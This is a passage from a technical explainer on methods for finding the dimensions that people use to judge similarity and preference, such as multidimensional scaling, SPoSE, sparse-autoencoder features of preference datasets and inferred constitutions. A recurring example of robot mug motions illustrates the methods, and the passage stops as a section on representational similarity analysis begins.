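In the third step, the list with −1 for each of the four slow motions and +1 for each of the four fast ones is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2. Multiplying the list by the row for motion 1, entry by entry, and adding the products gives −2, twice the list's entry for motion 1. The same calculation with each of the other seven rows also gives twice the corresponding entry. The list for distance from the laptop also has eigenvalue 2, and the one for tilt has eigenvalue 1. The remaining five eigenvalues are 0, so the map has three dimensions.

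Scaling each list to length 1 and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the motions' coordinates, which are ±0.5 for speed, ±0.5 for distance and ±0.35 for tilt. Each eigenvalue equals the sum of the squared coordinates along its axis, so tilt accounts for one-fifth of the total spread.

Tilt gets its own axis, but speed and distance may not. Because speed and distance have equal eigenvalues, any two perpendicular directions in their shared plane fit the third step equally well. A computer might return one axis that runs from "slow and near" to "fast and far" and another that runs from "slow and far" to "fast and near". The distances between motions are the same either way. The judgments therefore show that the plane has two dimensions, but not which directions in it people would recognize as dimensions.

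Real judgments rarely match distances in any space exactly, so some eigenvalues are usually negative. Researchers keep the largest positive ones and treat the rest as error.

### Using only the order of the judgments

Classical MDS takes the size of each judgment literally. If people can say that one pair of motions is more different than another but not by how much, this asks too much of the data. Kruskal (1964), in *Multidimensional Scaling by Optimizing Goodness of Fit to a Nonmetric Hypothesis*, assumed only that distances in the map should rise with dissimilarity. He measured how badly a map violates this assumption by its stress:

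stress = √[ Σ (d̂ᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ² ]

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between items i and j in the map, and both sums run over all pairs. Monotone regression chooses the d̂ᵢⱼ to be as close as possible to these distances without ever decreasing as the dissimilarity increases. If the distances already follow the order of the dissimilarities, each d̂ᵢⱼ equals dᵢⱼ and the stress is 0.

There is no formula for the best map, so a program searches for it. *Categorization of Natural Dynamic Audiovisual Scenes* describes the procedure for 19 scenes. The program places the scenes at random, compares the order of the distances between them with the order of the similarity judgments, moves the scenes to improve the agreement, and repeats. The search can stop at a map that no small move improves, even though a better map exists. According to Groenen and Borg, this happens often when the map has few dimensions,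 so it makes sense to run the search from several starting positions.

Low stress doesn't guarantee that the map contains every dimension people noticed. Take a flat map of the mug motions that has only speed and distance, with the tilted and level versions of each motion at the same point:

| The two motions differ in | Dissimilarity | Distance in the flat map |
|---|---|---|
| tilt | 0.71 | 0 |
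| speed or distance | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| speed or distance, and tilt | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| speed and distance | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| all three | 1.58 | 1.41 |

The distances never fall as the dissimilarities rise, so the stress is exactly 0, even though the map has lost tilt altogether. The map would agree perfectly with the embedding from the first mug example, which had no direction for tilt either. Comparing the distances with the dissimilarities themselves, without the monotone regression, gives a stress of 0.28 and reveals the problem. Another remedy is to change the motions. If the set included a mug tilted so steeply that people found the tilt more striking than a change of speed, the flat map would break the required order, because a pair at distance 0 would have to be farther apart than a pair at distance 1. Groenen and Borg note that methods that use the size of the judgments often produce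 fewer tight clusters of points than methods that use only their order.

### How many dimensions?

Adding dimensions to a map generally lowers its stress. In *Processing bimodal stimuli*, the stress was 0.217 with three dimensions, 0.167 with four and 0.129 with five. Researchers commonly graph these values in a scree plot and look for the point where the curve flattens. In *The Perception of Naturalness Correlates with Low-Level Visual Features of Environmental Scenes*, the curve for judgments of outdoor scenes flattened at four dimensions in all four datasets.

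The point is often hard to locate, and convenience can influence the choice. *Altered representation of facial expressions after early visual deprivation* uses four dimensions because the stress fell little beyond four and more dimensions would have been difficult to interpret. But people may use a dimension that researchers find hard to name. A comparison with shuffled data is fairer. *If painters give you lemons, squeeze the knowledge out of them*, a study of how people see citrus fruit in paintings, includes a second curve in its scree plots to show how far the stress falls when the similarity ratings are randomly rearranged.

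In held-out prediction, a stricter method, researchers hide some of the similarities, fit maps with one, two, three or more dimensions to the rest, and see which map best predicts the hidden values. A map with too few dimensions misses real structure, and one with too many fits noise. Mahner and colleagues point out that entries in a similarity table depend on one another. If A is nearly identical to B, and B to C, then A can't be very different from C. The visible entries may therefore already determine the hidden ones, which favors maps with too many dimensions. To reduce this problem, they discard much of the table before hiding anything. In simulations where they knew the true number of dimensions, this method's estimates were closer to it than those from the scree plot or parallel analysis, which keeps dimensions whose eigenvalues are larger than those of random data.

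All of these methods are most likely to miss weak dimensions. If tilt added 0.05 to the squared dissimilarities instead of 0.5, its eigenvalue would be 0.1, compared with 2 for speed. Any of the methods might then miss it if the judgments were noisy, even though the same people might refuse every tilted mug when they have to choose.

### Naming the axes

The map comes without labels, and as the tie between speed and distance showed, its axes may not correspond to anything people would name. Researchers can find out where a property lies by collecting ratings of it separately. They ask people how fast each motion looks, for example, and fit the regression

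rating = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃

where the x's are a motion's coordinates in the map. The three b's form an arrow that points in the direction of increasing speed, and the quality of the fit shows how much of the property the map contains. Suppose the computer has returned the two diagonal axes for the mug, and people rate slow motions −1 and fast ones +1. The regression then gives b₁ = b₂ = 1.41 and b₃ = 0, so the arrow for speed runs exactly halfway between the first two axes, and the fit is perfect.

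An old experiment with Morse code shows such a diagonal in real data. Groenen and Borg describe how 598 people who didn't know the code listened to pairs of signals and judged whether the two were the same. A two-dimensional map of their confusions separates long signals from short ones along a diagonal, and signals made mostly of dashes from signals made mostly of dots along the vertical. The listeners hadn't been asked about either property. Groenen and Borg then required the map to line up with both properties, which raised the stress only from 0.18 to 0.21.

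A good fit can mislead in two ways. First, a regression with enough dimensions can fit any ratings. In a seven-dimensional map of eight motions, even random ratings would fit perfectly, so researchers should check whether the arrow predicts ratings of motions they left out of the regression. Second, properties can be correlated. If the robot's motors whine whenever it moves fast, ratings of noise will fit the map as well as ratings of speed do, even if nobody paid attention to noise when judging similarity.

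### Fixing the axes with differences between people

Regression also requires someone to think of the property first. INDSCAL, a method that Carroll and Chang published in 1970, uses differences between people to fix the axes instead. It assumes that everyone shares the same dimensions but gives them different weights. The squared dissimilarity of items i and j for person k is

δ²ᵢⱼₖ = Σₛ wₖₛ (xᵢₛ − xⱼₛ)²

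where xᵢₛ is the position of item i on shared dimension s and wₖₛ is the weight that person k gives to that dimension.

Suppose Ana attends mainly to speed and Ben mainly to distance from the laptop. A change of speed adds 4 to Ana's squared dissimilarities and a change of distance adds 1. For Ben, speed adds 1 and distance adds 4. If the shared axes are speed and distance, weights of 4 and 1 reproduce Ana's judgments, and weights of 1 and 4 reproduce Ben's. If the axes are the two diagonals, no weights can reproduce either person's judgments. A change of speed or distance moves a motion equally far along both diagonals, so either change adds the same amount, (w₁ + w₂)/2, to the squared dissimilarity. Averaging Ana's and Ben's judgments would remove the information that distinguishes the two pairs of axes, because both changes add 2.5 on average and both pairs fit that equally well.

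The axes are less certain than this example suggests. Groenen and Borg report that rotated axes often explained people's data almost as well, and that giving each person separate weights could improve the fit only slightly over equal weights, even when those weights varied widely. The weights also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale for the shared map, so researchers can conclude that Ana gives speed more weight than Ben does, but not that Ana gives speed more weight than distance. Market researchers had hoped to learn from INDSCAL which dimensions matter most when people perceive products, and the method became less popular once these restrictions became clear.

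### Dimensions from triplets

Even with these aids, MDS axes are often hard to interpret beyond the first few. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (Zheng, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) introduced SPoSE (Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding), which works directly on triplet choices and restricts the coordinates to make them easier to interpret. No coordinate may be negative, so each one measures how much of some property an item has. A penalty also pushes most coordinates to zero, which leaves each item with only a few properties. Both restrictions limit how the axes can be rotated, because a rotation would usually make some coordinates negative and many more nonzero.

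The similarity sᵢⱼ of two items is the dot product of their coordinates. The probability that people keep i and j together and reject k is

exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ)]

Training adjusts the coordinates to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, with a penalty of λ times the sum of all coordinates. The researchers try several values of λ and keep the one that best predicts held-out choices.

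SPoSE would probably need more than three dimensions for the mug example. If "fast" were the only dimension for speed, two slow motions would both score 0 on it, so being slow would not make them more similar. The model therefore needs separate dimensions for "fast" and "slow", "near" and "far", and "level" and "tilted", which means its number of dimensions is not comparable with the number in MDS. Suppose that sharing a speed adds 1 to the similarity of two motions, sharing a distance adds 1, and sharing a tilt adds 0.5. Among motions 1 (slow, far, level), 7 (fast, near, level) and 8 (fast, near, tilted), the similarity is 2 for motions 7 and 8, 0.5 for 1 and 7, and 0 for 1 and 8. The formula predicts that 74% of people will pick motion 1 as the odd one out, 16% motion 8 and 10% motion 7.

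The largest application is to everyday objects. Hebart and an earlier team obtained 49 dimensions, such as "colorful" and "animal-related", from 1.46 million choices. Hebart and colleagues then extended the collection to 4.70 million choices by 12,340 people. They had estimated that 4.5 to 5 million choices would give about 66.5 dimensions, and they found 66. Some new dimensions separated properties that had been mixed, such as "plant-related" and "green", and others were narrower, such as "dessert" instead of "food".

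Increasing the number of dimensions from 49 to 66 did not improve the overall prediction of held-out choices, with accuracy of 64.6% for the 49 dimensions and 64.1% for the 66, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Because people disagree on some choices, the best score any model could reach, called the noise ceiling, was 68% to 69%. The 66 dimensions did better at predicting similarities within a category, such as between two animals, in seven of eight datasets. All the mug motions belong to a single category, so an overall score across very different behaviors would be a poor guide to whether dimensions like tilt have been found.

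The number 66 isn't special, since 49 dimensions predict choices about as well. The longer list may still be more useful for testing an embedding because it provides more candidates to check. But a dimension that appears in one solution but not another needs to be confirmed by a separate experiment.

Bockes and colleagues used SPoSE on action videos. They started with 100 dimensions, of which 28 remained after training, and 20 runs from different random starting values left 26.65 on average. To check the dimensions, they showed 21 new participants a scale for each one, with videos placed along it from very typical to not typical at all. The participants suggested a name for each dimension and placed 20 further videos on its scale. Similarities calculated from their placements correlated at 0.78 with those calculated from the model, so people could evidently use the dimensions without being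 told what they meant. However, this figure pools all 28 dimensions, so it could be high even if a few made no sense to anyone. It also shows only that people can use the dimensions when asked, not that the people who made the original choices relied on them.

### AI models as judges

Researchers could avoid the cost of collecting judgments from people by paying for judgments from AI models instead. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) summarizes a study in which Du and colleagues had ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, both since superseded, make odd-one-out choices about the same 1,854 objects. SPoSE yielded 66 dimensions for each model, and most were easy to interpret.

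Sanders and colleagues compared dimensions one by one. They had several vision-language models rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs of rock pictures, made an eight-dimensional map from each model's ratings, and rotated and stretched it to match human data on the same pictures. For GPT-4o, the correlation with the human dimension was 0.93 for lightness and 0.91 for shininess, but only 0.32 for hue (red versus green). The hue correlation rose to 0.80 with ten dimensions, which shows that the ratings contained hue information that the eight-dimensional map had mostly lost. The team also made an eight-dimensional map for ResNet-50, an image classifier, using its internal distances in place of ratings, and the hue correlation was 0.009.

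The maps from GPT-4o and Llama 4 were also better than the map from human ratings at predicting how people sort rocks into categories. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the models capture a less noisy version of human perception. This is plausible because most pairs had only one or two human ratings, and a map from more human ratings might predict the categories equally well.

A model that makes the same choices as people may not use the same dimensions. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* removed one dimension at a time from the human and network embeddings and measured how much the predicted choice changed. In a sizable fraction of triplets, people and the network made the same choice for different reasons, with people relying more on what the objects mean. E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure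 of Human Cognition*, tried to teach models the human reasons. For each triplet, they identified the human dimension that mattered most, had a language model turn it into a written explanation, and trained vision-language models on the explanations and choices together. The trained models matched 56% to 57% of held-out human choices, compared with the 64% that the 66 dimensions predict by themselves.

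A model's judgments can suggest candidate dimensions cheaply, but a dimension that doesn't affect those judgments will be missing from the model's map, however many judgments are collected. The five language models that misjudged how comfortable older adults felt with a robot, for example, would have been a poor guide to that dimension. People still need to judge a smaller set of behaviors, chosen to vary on the candidate dimensions.

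### Dimensions that cannot appear

Human judgments have blind spots too. As the action studies showed, a dimension that never varies in the material cannot emerge, and neither can one that people ignore when they judge likeness. The mug shows three ways to lose tilt:

- The robot holds the mug level in every recording. Only four motions remain, with eigenvalues of 1 for speed and 1 for distance.
- Tilt varies, but people ignore it when they judge likeness. The eigenvalues for the eight motions are 2, 2 and 0.
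- The mug is tilted in every fast motion and level in every slow one. The eigenvalues for these four motions are 1.5 and 1, and the larger belongs to an axis that mixes speed with tilt.

In each case the map has two dimensions and fits the judgments perfectly, so researchers can't detect the problem from the fit. The first and third problems come from the recordings, and researchers can prevent them by varying each candidate dimension independently of the others. But they can only vary dimensions they think of, and routine decisions can exclude one unintentionally. Bockes and colleagues, for example, removed the sound from their videos, so none of their 28 dimensions could reflect how an action sounds.

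The dimensions people use depend partly on the question they are asked. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, Kim, Quek and colleagues (2026) had 695 students judge triplets drawn from the same 190 objects. Some judged by appearance, some by what the objects are and do, and some by where the objects occur together. A worked example showed those judging by place that a chick goes with a tractor, since both could be on a farm, rather than with a parrot. For each criterion, one group saw pictures and another saw words. When the six resulting dissimilarity matrices were mapped by similarity, the picture and word versions of each criterion lay close together, so the criterion evidently shaped the judgments more than the format did.

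Because Kim and colleagues trained their participants to follow one criterion and ignore the others, their experiment provides little evidence of how people judge similarity on their own. Still, asking people to compare the mug motions by how careful they look might lead them to consider tilt when a general question about similarity does not, though the researcher would then have suggested the criterion.

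If motions 7 and 8 are at the same point, the researcher can show people just those two and ask whether they see a difference. People who don't see one can't base their choices on it. Those who notice the tilt may have considered it irrelevant to similarity but still want the robot to keep the mug level.

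## What do critiques and choices add?

People's choices between motions 7 and 8 show whether they care about the mug's tilt, because the two motions differ in nothing else. Most recorded choices are harder to interpret. Two answers from an AI assistant may differ in length, tone, layout and content at once, and the record shows only which answer someone picked. Critiques give reasons, but most collections of choices don't include critiques, and people can be wrong about their own reasons. Researchers have therefore developed ways to extract dimensions from thousands of choices, usually with a language model describing the dimensions in words.

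### Features of the difference between two responses

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, analyzed seven collections of choices between two texts. They include votes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, upvotes on Reddit comments, and four datasets built for training or studying AI assistants (HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment and PKU-SafeRLHF). The seventh is the preference mixture used to train the Tulu 3 models. For each pair, the team embedded responses A and B with a general-purpose text encoder from OpenAI, which produces 1,536 numbers, and subtracted one list from the other:

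e = φ(A) − φ(B)

They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. An autoencoder compresses its input into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the input from that list. Here the list has 32 numbers, called features, and the rebuilt difference (leaving out a constant) is

ê = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂

Each z is the value of a feature for this pair, and each d is a direction in the embedding space, the same for all pairs. Training adjusts the directions and the rule for calculating the z's to bring ê as close to e as possible. "Sparse" means that all but the largest z's are set to zero, which leaves about four features per pair. Because the autoencoder can use so few directions for each pair, it does best with directions that recur across many pairs, such as one for emoji use.

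In the mug embedding, which has directions only for speed and distance, motion 7 minus motion 1 is (2, −2). An autoencoder could describe this with features for "faster" at +2 and "farther from the laptop" at −2. Swapping the two motions flips both signs. Ordinary sparse autoencoders discard negative values, so they end up with one feature for "A is faster" and another for "B is faster". Movva and colleagues kept negative values to avoid this duplication.

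The features start without descriptions, so for each one GPT-5 read five pairs with high values and described what distinguished the two responses. A smaller model then used only the description to judge which response showed more of the feature in 300 other pairs. The team dropped any feature whose values did not correlate significantly with these judgments. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features remained, compared with only 4.9 when the team replaced the autoencoder with principal components (the directions along which the differences vary most). However, the descriptions fit the autoencoder's features only loosely, with an average correlation of 0.33.

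Only the last step uses people's choices. For each feature, the team fitted the regression

Pr(people choose A) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

where z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count. A positive β means that people tend to choose the response with more of the feature, after allowing for length. To make the results easier to read, the team converted β into a change in win rate, the share of comparisons that a response wins. On LMArena, headings, lists and bold type raised the win rate by 19 percentage points, and refusing the user's request lowered it by 31.

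### What a dataset can measure

Movva and colleagues distinguish between the preferences a dataset can measure and those its annotators express. A dataset can measure a preference about a feature only if the feature differs within pairs of responses, not just across the dataset. If a researcher collected choices only for the 12 pairs in which both mug motions have the same tilt, half of the motions would have a tilted mug, but no choice could depend on tilt. The regression would find no effect of tilt, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that nobody minds a tilted mug.

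How responses differ depends on how they were produced. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the topic. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers with "diverse values", and these differ in content, such as whether they discuss environmental issues or offer practical steps. Researchers can check whether responses differ in the ways they want to study before paying anyone to choose between them, since the autoencoder doesn't need the choices.

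A measured preference can also turn out to be close to zero. In Community Alignment, making the answer depend on the user's circumstances changed the win rate by only 1 point. But an average can hide disagreement. Using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points overall, yet an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. Preferences also reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. The dimensions people weigh, and especially the direction in which they weigh them, therefore depend on the group and setting.

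A feature's name may also differ from what people were judging. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasized sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked, so the annotators were probably judging relevance. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to avoid sustainability even when a user asks about it.

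As the team acknowledges, the regression shows only that a feature is associated with people's choices. A "measurable" difference is one that appears in the embedding, whether or not anyone noticed it.

### How much the features explain

To measure how much the 32 features miss, the team compared them with a reward model made by fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.2 on the same choices. They scored both by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random pair that A won than to a random pair that B won. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The reward model averaged 0.766 and the features 0.672. Averaged over the datasets, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's gain over guessing and 84% of the gain from using all 1,536 numbers of the embedding. Their share of the reward model's gain ranged from 30% on HH-RLHF to 93% on LMArena.

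These figures are shares of what another model could predict, which doesn't include everything that influenced people. A feature can also predict choices without being the reason for them. For part of Community Alignment, annotators wrote down why they preferred a response, and the autoencoder never used these explanations. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the four or so features active for that pair. The rate for four randomly chosen inactive features was 33.3%, so the explanations do agree with the active features more than chance would predict, but the judge also accepted many matches with features that didn't apply to the pair.

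The explanations that matched nothing may be more useful for finding missing dimensions. One annotator chose a plot outline because it was "the most structured", while the strongest feature for that pair concerned time management. This mismatch could come from a vague explanation or a badly named feature. But if the same unmatched reason kept coming up, it would be a good candidate for a dimension that the 32 features, or the embedding itself, missed.

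### From reasons to directions

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, work in the opposite order. They begin with reasons in ordinary language, turn these into named dimensions, and only then look for the dimensions in an embedding. Their method has five stages:

1. Sample 100 pairs of options, such as two movies, ranging from pairs that are close together in the embedding to pairs that are far apart.
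2. Have a language model (Qwen3-32B) imagine a large, diverse group of people choosing between the two options, and write five short reasons for each side.
3. Have the model merge the resulting 1,000 reasons into about 50 themes, and condense these into 10 or 15 dimensions, each with a name and a description of its low and high ends.
4. Have the model judge which of two options has more of each dimension. It judges every pair twice, with the order swapped, and the program keeps only consistent verdicts. A Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that option i beats option j with probability σ(sᵢ − sⱼ), then turns the verdicts into a score s for every option.
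5. Find the direction v in the embedding that best predicts these scores.

The fifth stage uses ridge regression, which minimizes

Σ (s − v · φ)² + α|v|²

where φ is an option's embedding and the sum runs over all options. The embedding has 4,096 numbers per option and the largest collection had only 300 options, so without the penalty α|v|² many directions would fit the scores perfectly. For moral dilemmas, the dimensions included moral integrity, privacy and respect for tradition. For movies, they included humor, action and emotional depth, and for AI responses conciseness, structure and emotional resonance.

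### What coverage measures

Wojtowicz and colleagues evaluate a set of dimensions partly by its coverage:

Cov(V) = tr(VᵀCV) / tr(C)

C is the covariance matrix of the difference between the embeddings of two randomly drawn options. The columns of V are perpendicular to each other, have length 1, and span the same space as the named directions. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Coverage is therefore the share of the embedding's variation between options that lies along the named directions. Principal components give the highest coverage possible with the same number of directions.

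| Domain | Options | Dimensions | Coverage | Share of the highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 300 | 10 | 15.1% | 57.8% |
| Movies | 100 | 10 | 14.6% | 46.8% |
| Wines | 100 | 15 | 17.2% | 53.0% |
| AI responses | 50 | 15 | 6.2% | 14.4% |

The result for AI responses looks poor, but it is the least certain because it rests on 50 responses. Wojtowicz and colleagues call the quantity they divide up "choice variance", but its formula contains no choices, so the figures of 15% for moral dilemmas and 6% for AI responses don't show that the dimensions explain those shares of people's decisions.

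In the mug example, coverage can differ greatly from how well the dimensions predict choices. Suppose that an embedding represents tilt only faintly, with coordinates of −1 or +1 for speed and for distance, and −0.2 or +0.2 for tilt. The variances are 1, 1 and 0.04, which add up to 2.04, so speed and distance together have a coverage of 2/2.04, or 98%, and tilt has 2%. For the earlier users who put a level mug before everything else, speed and distance predict only 71% of choices, while tilt alone predicts 79% (all 16 pairs that differ in tilt and, by guessing, half of the other 12). If the embedding left out tilt, the coverage of speed and distance would rise to 100%.

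High coverage thus shows that the named dimensions account for most of what the embedding distinguishes, but it can't show that the embedding distinguishes what people care about.

### Better predictions and better-liked profiles

In two experiments, 450 participants each made 20 choices between actions in moral dilemmas, and another 449 each made 20 choices between movies. About a third of each group only made choices. For these participants, Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted one model restricted to the ten named directions and another restricted to ten random directions in the same embedding, and used each model to predict every choice from the participant's other 19. The model with the named directions was more accurate by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for movies.

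Random directions are a weak baseline, and all participants shared a single random set. Ten principal components predicted movie choices about as well as the named directions did, but dilemma choices less well. Using named dimensions therefore didn't reduce accuracy. But because the unnamed components did about as well for movies, the accuracy doesn't confirm that people chose movies by humor, action and emotional depth in particular.

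The remaining participants also gave feedback. After each choice, they saw three inferences about themselves, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". One group could confirm or remove each inference, and another could change its level on a five-step scale. A second model used both the choices and this feedback. At the end, participants compared two profiles of their preferences, one from this model and one based on the choices alone, without knowing which was which.

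| Group | Change in accuracy from feedback | Preference for the edited profile |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, confirm or remove | +4.5 points | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, change level | +2.3 points | +0.64 |
| Movies, confirm or remove | −0.7 points | +1.07 |
| Movies, change level | +2.6 points | +1.37 |

The last column gives the mean on a six-point scale where positive numbers favor the edited profile. In the movie group that confirmed or removed inferences, the feedback didn't improve predictions, yet participants favored the edited profile more strongly than either dilemma group did. They also rated the edited model's predictions as more accurate.

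The accuracy figures depend on settings the team tuned after the experiment, but the profiles used earlier settings. With those earlier settings, feedback added 0.1 points of accuracy for this group and 0.5 for the other movie group, neither significant. So both movie groups preferred profiles from models that did not predict their choices significantly better.

Participants may just have recognized what they had confirmed a few minutes earlier. Someone can also sincerely agree that they love suspense and still pick tonight's movie for its lead actor. If people agree that a dimension describes how they judge, that is a reason to test it, but it doesn't show that the dimension drives their choices.

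### Written principles

An earlier method uses written principles instead of directions. In constitutional AI, a language model judges responses by a list of principles, called a constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses the process and infers the principles from the judgments. A language model reads a pair of texts along with the human choice and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and has the model apply each to the whole dataset. It discards principles that are wrong more often than right and, by default, those that apply to less than 10% of the pairs. Findeis and colleagues test the final list by measuring how many of the original choices a language model can reconstruct when it follows the list.

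This test works best when people's preferences differ from the model's. On AlpacaEval, a set of human choices between AI responses, GPT-4o reconstructed the choices about equally well with and without the principles, because it already tended to agree with people. When Findeis and colleagues reversed every choice, the principles raised GPT-4o's agreement with the reversed choices from 27% to 66%. A high reconstruction score on ordinary data may therefore reflect the model's existing preferences more than the principles.

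Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, that a list of principles doesn't specify what to do when they conflict. Given the same principles, a language model that read the whole list agreed with a simple majority vote among the principles only 73% of the time. Different models applying the same principle agreed on which response it favored 73% of the time, compared with 80.5% for repeated runs of one model. The paper also reports each principle's "coverage", by which they mean the share of comparisons to which it applies. Rewriting the principles to improve their coverage and accuracy raised reconstruction by only about 1 point.

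Movva and colleagues compared their features with these principles, taking the top ten from each method on each of five datasets. When a regression included all ten from one method for a dataset, 43 of their 50 features significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles were more general and missed some large effects, including the preference on LMArena for unsafe answers over refusals. When the team put both sets into the same regression, 34 features and 21 principles remained significant, so each method captured something the other missed.

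### Looking for dimensions inside the embedding under test

An autoencoder trained on an embedding can't reliably show whether that embedding lacks a dimension, because the list of dimensions to check comes from the embedding itself. In the mug embedding without tilt, motion 7 minus motion 8 is (0, 0), so every feature is zero for this pair. Even if a thousand users all choose the level mug, no feature can explain their choice. The autoencoder will return speed and distance, which the embedding represents very well, and the researcher will learn nothing about tilt.

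Movva and colleagues wanted to describe datasets rather than test embeddings, so this doesn't undermine their results. But one of their decisions shows the problem. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness. People do judge answers on correctness, so if they had kept those questions, the autoencoder would probably have missed the dimension that mattered most.

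Comparing an embedding with a reward model that reads the responses themselves can reveal possible problems with the embedding. On HH-RLHF, a regression on the full embedding reached an AUC of 0.647, while the reward model reached 0.789. Adding information about how each response relates to its prompt raised the embedding's AUC only to 0.674. The remaining gap could mean that the embedding lacks dimensions people weigh, or that it contains them in a form that a simple regression can't use.

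The second explanation has some support. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) used the same text encoder to predict choices made by AI judges. The AUC was 0.61 to 0.66 with 32 autoencoder features, and 0.81 to 0.84 with features from a neural network trained on the embeddings to predict the choices. The network also had the prompts, which may explain part of the improvement. But at most 6 of its 32 features had a description that passed the test, compared with 18 from the autoencoder. A gap in prediction can therefore show that a list of dimensions is incomplete, but it doesn't identify what is missing.

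It helps to extract the dimensions from a different embedding from the one being tested. When Movva and colleagues repeated their analysis of HH-RLHF with a second encoder, they matched each feature to its nearest counterpart and found very similar pairs, such as two features for refusing to help with harmful acts. This is reassuring about the features both encoders found, but a feature with no counterpart would be more interesting for testing an embedding, and two text encoders may well have the same gaps.

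The three methods differ in how far they depend on the embedding:

| Method | What people supplied | Who put the dimensions into words | Could it find a dimension the embedding lacks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movva and colleagues | choices | a language model, from the features | no |
| Wojtowicz and colleagues | choices, only to test the result | a language model, from imagined reasons | yes, but may then drop it |
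| Findeis and colleagues | choices | a language model, from the choices | yes |

Wojtowicz and colleagues' dimensions come from the text of the options, so their list could include tilt even if the embedding did not. The fifth stage would then find no direction that predicts the tilt scores of new options, which would be evidence that the embedding lacks tilt. But for the two experiments, the team started with a larger list and kept the ten dimensions along which the embeddings varied most. That makes sense for prediction, since a model can't use a dimension that the embedding barely represents. In a test of the embedding, the same filter would remove the poorly represented dimensions that the researcher is trying to find.

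### Reasons that no person gave

In Wojtowicz and colleagues' second stage, a language model generated all the reasons, based on what people might say. People took part only later, by making choices and reacting to the dimensions. If the model doesn't generate a reason that matters to people, none of the later stages can add it.

AI models favor different things than people do when they make the choices themselves. Wedgwood and colleagues found that three AI judges preferred responses built around concrete structures and measurable processes, while people preferred flexibility and openness to uncertainty. On legal questions from Reddit, GPT-5.1 agreed with users' votes only about 30% of the time. A model may be better at imagining other people's reasons, which is a different task from choosing, but that needs checking too.

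One way to check is to compare the model's reasons with those of people who judged the same pair. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) scores a model's critique by its overlap with the main arguments in a human critique. It counts only arguments that would justify the choice on their own, and if the human critic found a fatal error, it counts only that error. A similar score for a list of dimensions would show which human reasons the model missed. More elaborate ways of collecting reasons from models can't replace this comparison. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) found that pooling the rationales from many pairwise comparisons recovered features better than asking a model for them directly, but those rationales also came from AI judges.

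Researchers can also start from what people wrote. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, a program infers criteria from experts' margin comments, uses those criteria to predict which comments the experts made elsewhere, and revises them where the predictions fail. Each criterion includes the conditions under which it applies, so the criteria can cover concerns that arise only in certain passages. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) used people's informal write-ups of how they try out new AI models. Language models and researchers separately listed recurring qualities, then merged their lists and discarded qualities that were idiosyncratic or weakly supported. This keeps the list short but might remove a rarely mentioned dimension such as tilt.

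The most direct method is to ask people for their reasons as they choose. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, had users pick one of two options and describe which features mattered. Their method treats every feature the user didn't mention as irrelevant to that choice, and creates extra training examples by swapping those features between the two options. In a user study, the additional questions did not significantly increase users' effort.

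Inferring from silence that a feature doesn't matter is risky when people leave out something they care about. Suppose a user prefers motion 1 (slow, far, level) to motion 8 (fast, near, tilted) and explains, "It's slower and stays away from the laptop." Since the user didn't mention tilt, the method swaps the tilt of the two motions and adds an example in which the user prefers motion 2 (slow, far, tilted) to motion 7 (fast, near, level). If the user would never accept a tilted mug, this example is wrong, and a reward model trained on it would learn that tilt doesn't matter. Asking the user for one more choice, between motions 2 and 7, would reveal the mistake.

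## Does the embedding arrange behaviors as people do?

Researchers can turn people's similarity judgments into a table of how different each pair of behaviors seems, then draw a map from that table. They can't compare the map's coordinates directly with the embedding's, because CARP gives every story passage 2,048 numbers, a human map may have only three dimensions, and nobody knows which numbers correspond to which dimension. Neuroscientists had a similar problem comparing brain recordings with computer models, because a model's units don't match a recording's channels. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, solved it by comparing distances instead of coordinates. If the embedding arranges behaviors as people do, two behaviors that seem very different to people should be far apart in it, however many numbers it uses.

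### The procedure

Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe the method step by step. For a feedback embedding, the steps of representational similarity analysis (RSA) are:

1. Choose a set of behaviors.
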